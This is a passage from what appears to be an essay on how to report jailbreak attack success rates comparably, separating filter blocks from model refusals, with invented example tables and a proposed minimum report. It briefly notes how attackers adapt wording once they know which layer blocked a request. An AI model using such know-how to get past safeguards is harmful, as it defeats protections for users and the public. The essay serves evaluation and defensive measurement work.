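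CAISI has also published a statistical report, AI 800-3, which applies a new method to results from 22 models. CAISI advises evaluators to define their metric explicitly, because a single accuracy figure can measure two different things. The same advice would apply to an attack success rate.

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 as joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It explicitly excludes red-team and refusal testing, but its advice for ability tests covers part of what a comparable safety figure would have to report. It advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice, describe any jailbreaks they used to get past them, and keep full logs of both the model and the judge.

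The guidance doesn't specify whether a blocked request counts as a failure or is excluded from the score. It only advises evaluators to check their logs for unintended refusals, and says there is no robust way to avoid them. This gap affects even ability tests, as Claude Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond showed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in an appendix to its safety and security chapter, requires companies to show that their model evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Reproducibility at least implies that a company should record how it treated blocks, since another tester who treated them differently would get a different rate.

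UK AISI's Inspect tool comes closest to a working rule, because by default it usually scores a block as zero. But testers can change that setting, so two testers using Inspect can both report "accuracy" while counting blocks differently.

System cards are also hard to check from outside. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because Anthropic used internal testing tools and configurations that aren't public. Simula found similar practices across the industry and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas. The summary of the analysis doesn't mention blocked or ungraded attempts.

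Academic researchers have come closer to the question. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a checklist for developers to document their deployment assumptions and acknowledge that a safe model is not the same as a safe system.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for attack success rates that people intend to compare:

1. Define what the test measures, including what counts as success, which harmful goals the tester draws from, and what the attacker knows and can do.
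2. Make sure that the quantities are comparable and would support the claim.
3. Check that the prompts are harmful under that definition of success.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each system and each jailbreak method, where relevant.

None of the four mentions blocked requests, but a tester who followed the first two would have to decide whether the figure describes the model or the product. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often defined the success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. They warn that testers can rarely fix these problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing records weren't enough.

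### A minimum report

A tester who wants others to be able to compare a safety figure should publish at least the following:

1. The unit: what counts as one attempt, how many attempts the tester made at each goal, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals.
2. A table of all attempts by how they ended, which adds up to the total and notes any reruns or replaced requests.
3. The all-attempts rate and the generated-response rate, each under its own name.
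4. Upper and lower bounds wherever outcomes are unknown, including responses that the judge couldn't grade.
5. The filters that were on, their settings, the type of customer account, and the dates of the test.
6. The number of successes that reviewers dismissed, their reasons, and who the reviewers worked for.
7. The same table for harmless requests, with the same rule for blocks.

BioDisclose already gives both rates, and EnigmaForge lists the blocked items for each model. A report should ideally include the judge's error rates too, although measuring them takes more work because people have to grade a sample of responses from every system. A tester who only wants to show that a jailbreak is possible needs none of this, since a single example is enough.

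Two invented systems show what the report adds. A tester sends each of them the same 1,000 harmful requests, once each:

| Ending | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | 20 | 10 |
| Block before the model | 580 | 0 |
| Refusal by the model | 340 | 920 |
| Harmful answer | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Leaving out the errors gives these rates:

| Rate | System A | System B |
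|---|---|---|
| All-attempts | 60 of 980 (6.1%) | 70 of 990 (7.1%) |
| Generated-response | 60 of 400 (15.0%) | 70 of 990 (7.1%) |
| Bounds on the filter-off rate | 6.1% to 65.3% | 7.1% |

System A looks slightly safer by the first rate and about half as safe by the second. Each company could truthfully advertise the rate that makes its own product look safer.

If the attempts are independent, the gap between 6.1% and 7.1% could easily be due to chance, while the gap between 15.0% and 7.1% almost certainly isn't. But the larger gap compares rates on different sets of requests. A's model answered 15% of the 400 requests that its filter let through, and B's model answered 7.1% of nearly the whole list. On this evidence, the products are about equally safe, but we don't know which of the models behind them is safer.

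Given the figures in the table, A's model would be safer than B's only if it answered no more than 9 of the 580 blocked requests (1.6%) with the filter off. It answered 15% of the requests that reached it. The filter may have caught mostly crude requests that the model would have refused anyway, but a fall from 15% to 1.6% would still be very large. B's model is probably safer, and running the 580 requests with A's filter off would settle the question.

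The two systems' rates are close enough that even the errors matter. If every error had ended in a harmful answer, both systems would have a rate of 8.0% over the full 1,000 attempts. If none had, the rates would be 6.0% for A and 7.0% for B. If only A's 20 errors had, A would have the higher rate, 8.0% to 7.0%, so the order is in doubt. Rerunning the 30 requests that returned errors would take little work.

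Dismissals could also change the ranking. Suppose the judge first flagged 75 of A's responses, and A's own staff then reclassified 15 of them as refusals. Before that review, A's all-attempts rate would have been 7.7%, higher than B's. A reader who knows about the 15 can ask to see them, or at least treat A's lead with suspicion.

The unit would matter more if the tester had made ten attempts at each of 100 goals. A's 60 harmful answers could then have come from as few as six goals or as many as 60, so the success rate by goal could be from 6% to 60%. The table of endings doesn't show how many goals those answers came from, so the report needs a separate line for the unit.

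The tester also sends each system 500 harmless requests:

| Ending | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | 5 | 5 |
| Block before the model | 45 | 0 |
| Refusal by the model | 10 | 30 |
| Answer | 440 | 465 |
| Over-refusal, blocks counted | 55 of 495 (11.1%) | 30 of 495 (6.1%) |
| Over-refusal, blocks left out | 10 of 450 (2.2%) | 30 of 495 (6.1%) |

If the tester counts blocks in both rates, A does slightly better than B on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Leaving blocks out of both rates reverses both rankings. A beats B on both only if its company counts blocks on harmful requests and leaves out those on harmless ones, which would give A rates of 6.1% and 2.2%. Each figure is defensible by itself, so a reader would notice the selective counting only if the report stated the rule for each.

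### Objections to publishing the breakdown

An attacker can't learn from the total of 580 blocks which requests will get through. Companies could reasonably object to naming the layer that stopped an individual request, because an attacker who knows that a filter blocked it can try disguising the wording, and one who knows that the model refused can try a more persuasive story. But attackers can often tell already, since some companies label their blocks and researchers have learned to recognise unlabelled ones.

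A breakdown by topic would be riskier. If A's company revealed that its filter stopped 90% of chemistry requests but only 5% of cybersecurity ones, attackers would know to target cybersecurity. AAPOR lets researchers merge categories as long as readers can still calculate the standard rates. Similarly, the company could merge all topics and all types of filter, publish only the rows in the tables above, and give the details to a government institute. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, also calls for only high-level descriptions of companies' methods.

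Companies adjust their filters often, sometimes within weeks, so even a careful report could soon be out of date. Suppose A's company loosens its filter a week after the test, and 200 of the 580 blocked requests now get through. If the model answers 15% of them, the same share as before, A's all-attempts rate rises from 6.1% to 9.2% and A falls behind B. A buyer who relied on the older figure would have chosen the wrong product. That is a good reason to print the date and filter settings next to the rate, and to compare systems only if they were tested at about the same time.

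The company can update the report without repeating the whole test. It can run the new filter on the stored requests, send only the 200 newly admitted ones to the model, and recalculate. The result would still describe the old list of attacks, and attackers may now be using different ones.

A provider can also change a filter during a test without the tester knowing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider's changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. A tester can check for this by sending the same small set of requests at the beginning and end of the test. If many more are blocked the second time, the filter has probably changed.

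Outside testers can't always tell whether the filter or the model stopped a request, and this is the hardest objection to answer. An outsider testing A might see only that 920 requests went unanswered, without knowing that the filter blocked 580 and the model refused 340. They could still calculate the all-attempts rate of 6.1%, but they would know only that the generated-response rate was somewhere between 6.1%, if the model refused all 920, and 100%, if the filter blocked them all.

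An outsider in that position should report the 920 as "unanswered, cause unknown" and publish only the all-attempts rate. Pollsters similarly put phone numbers that nobody answers in a separate category.

The company can fill in the missing rows because it knows which layer stopped each request. Outsiders can't easily verify those rows, but they can check the all-attempts rate by sending the same requests through an ordinary account in the same week. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the tests probably used different filter settings or different rules for success, and the rest of the report should help show which.
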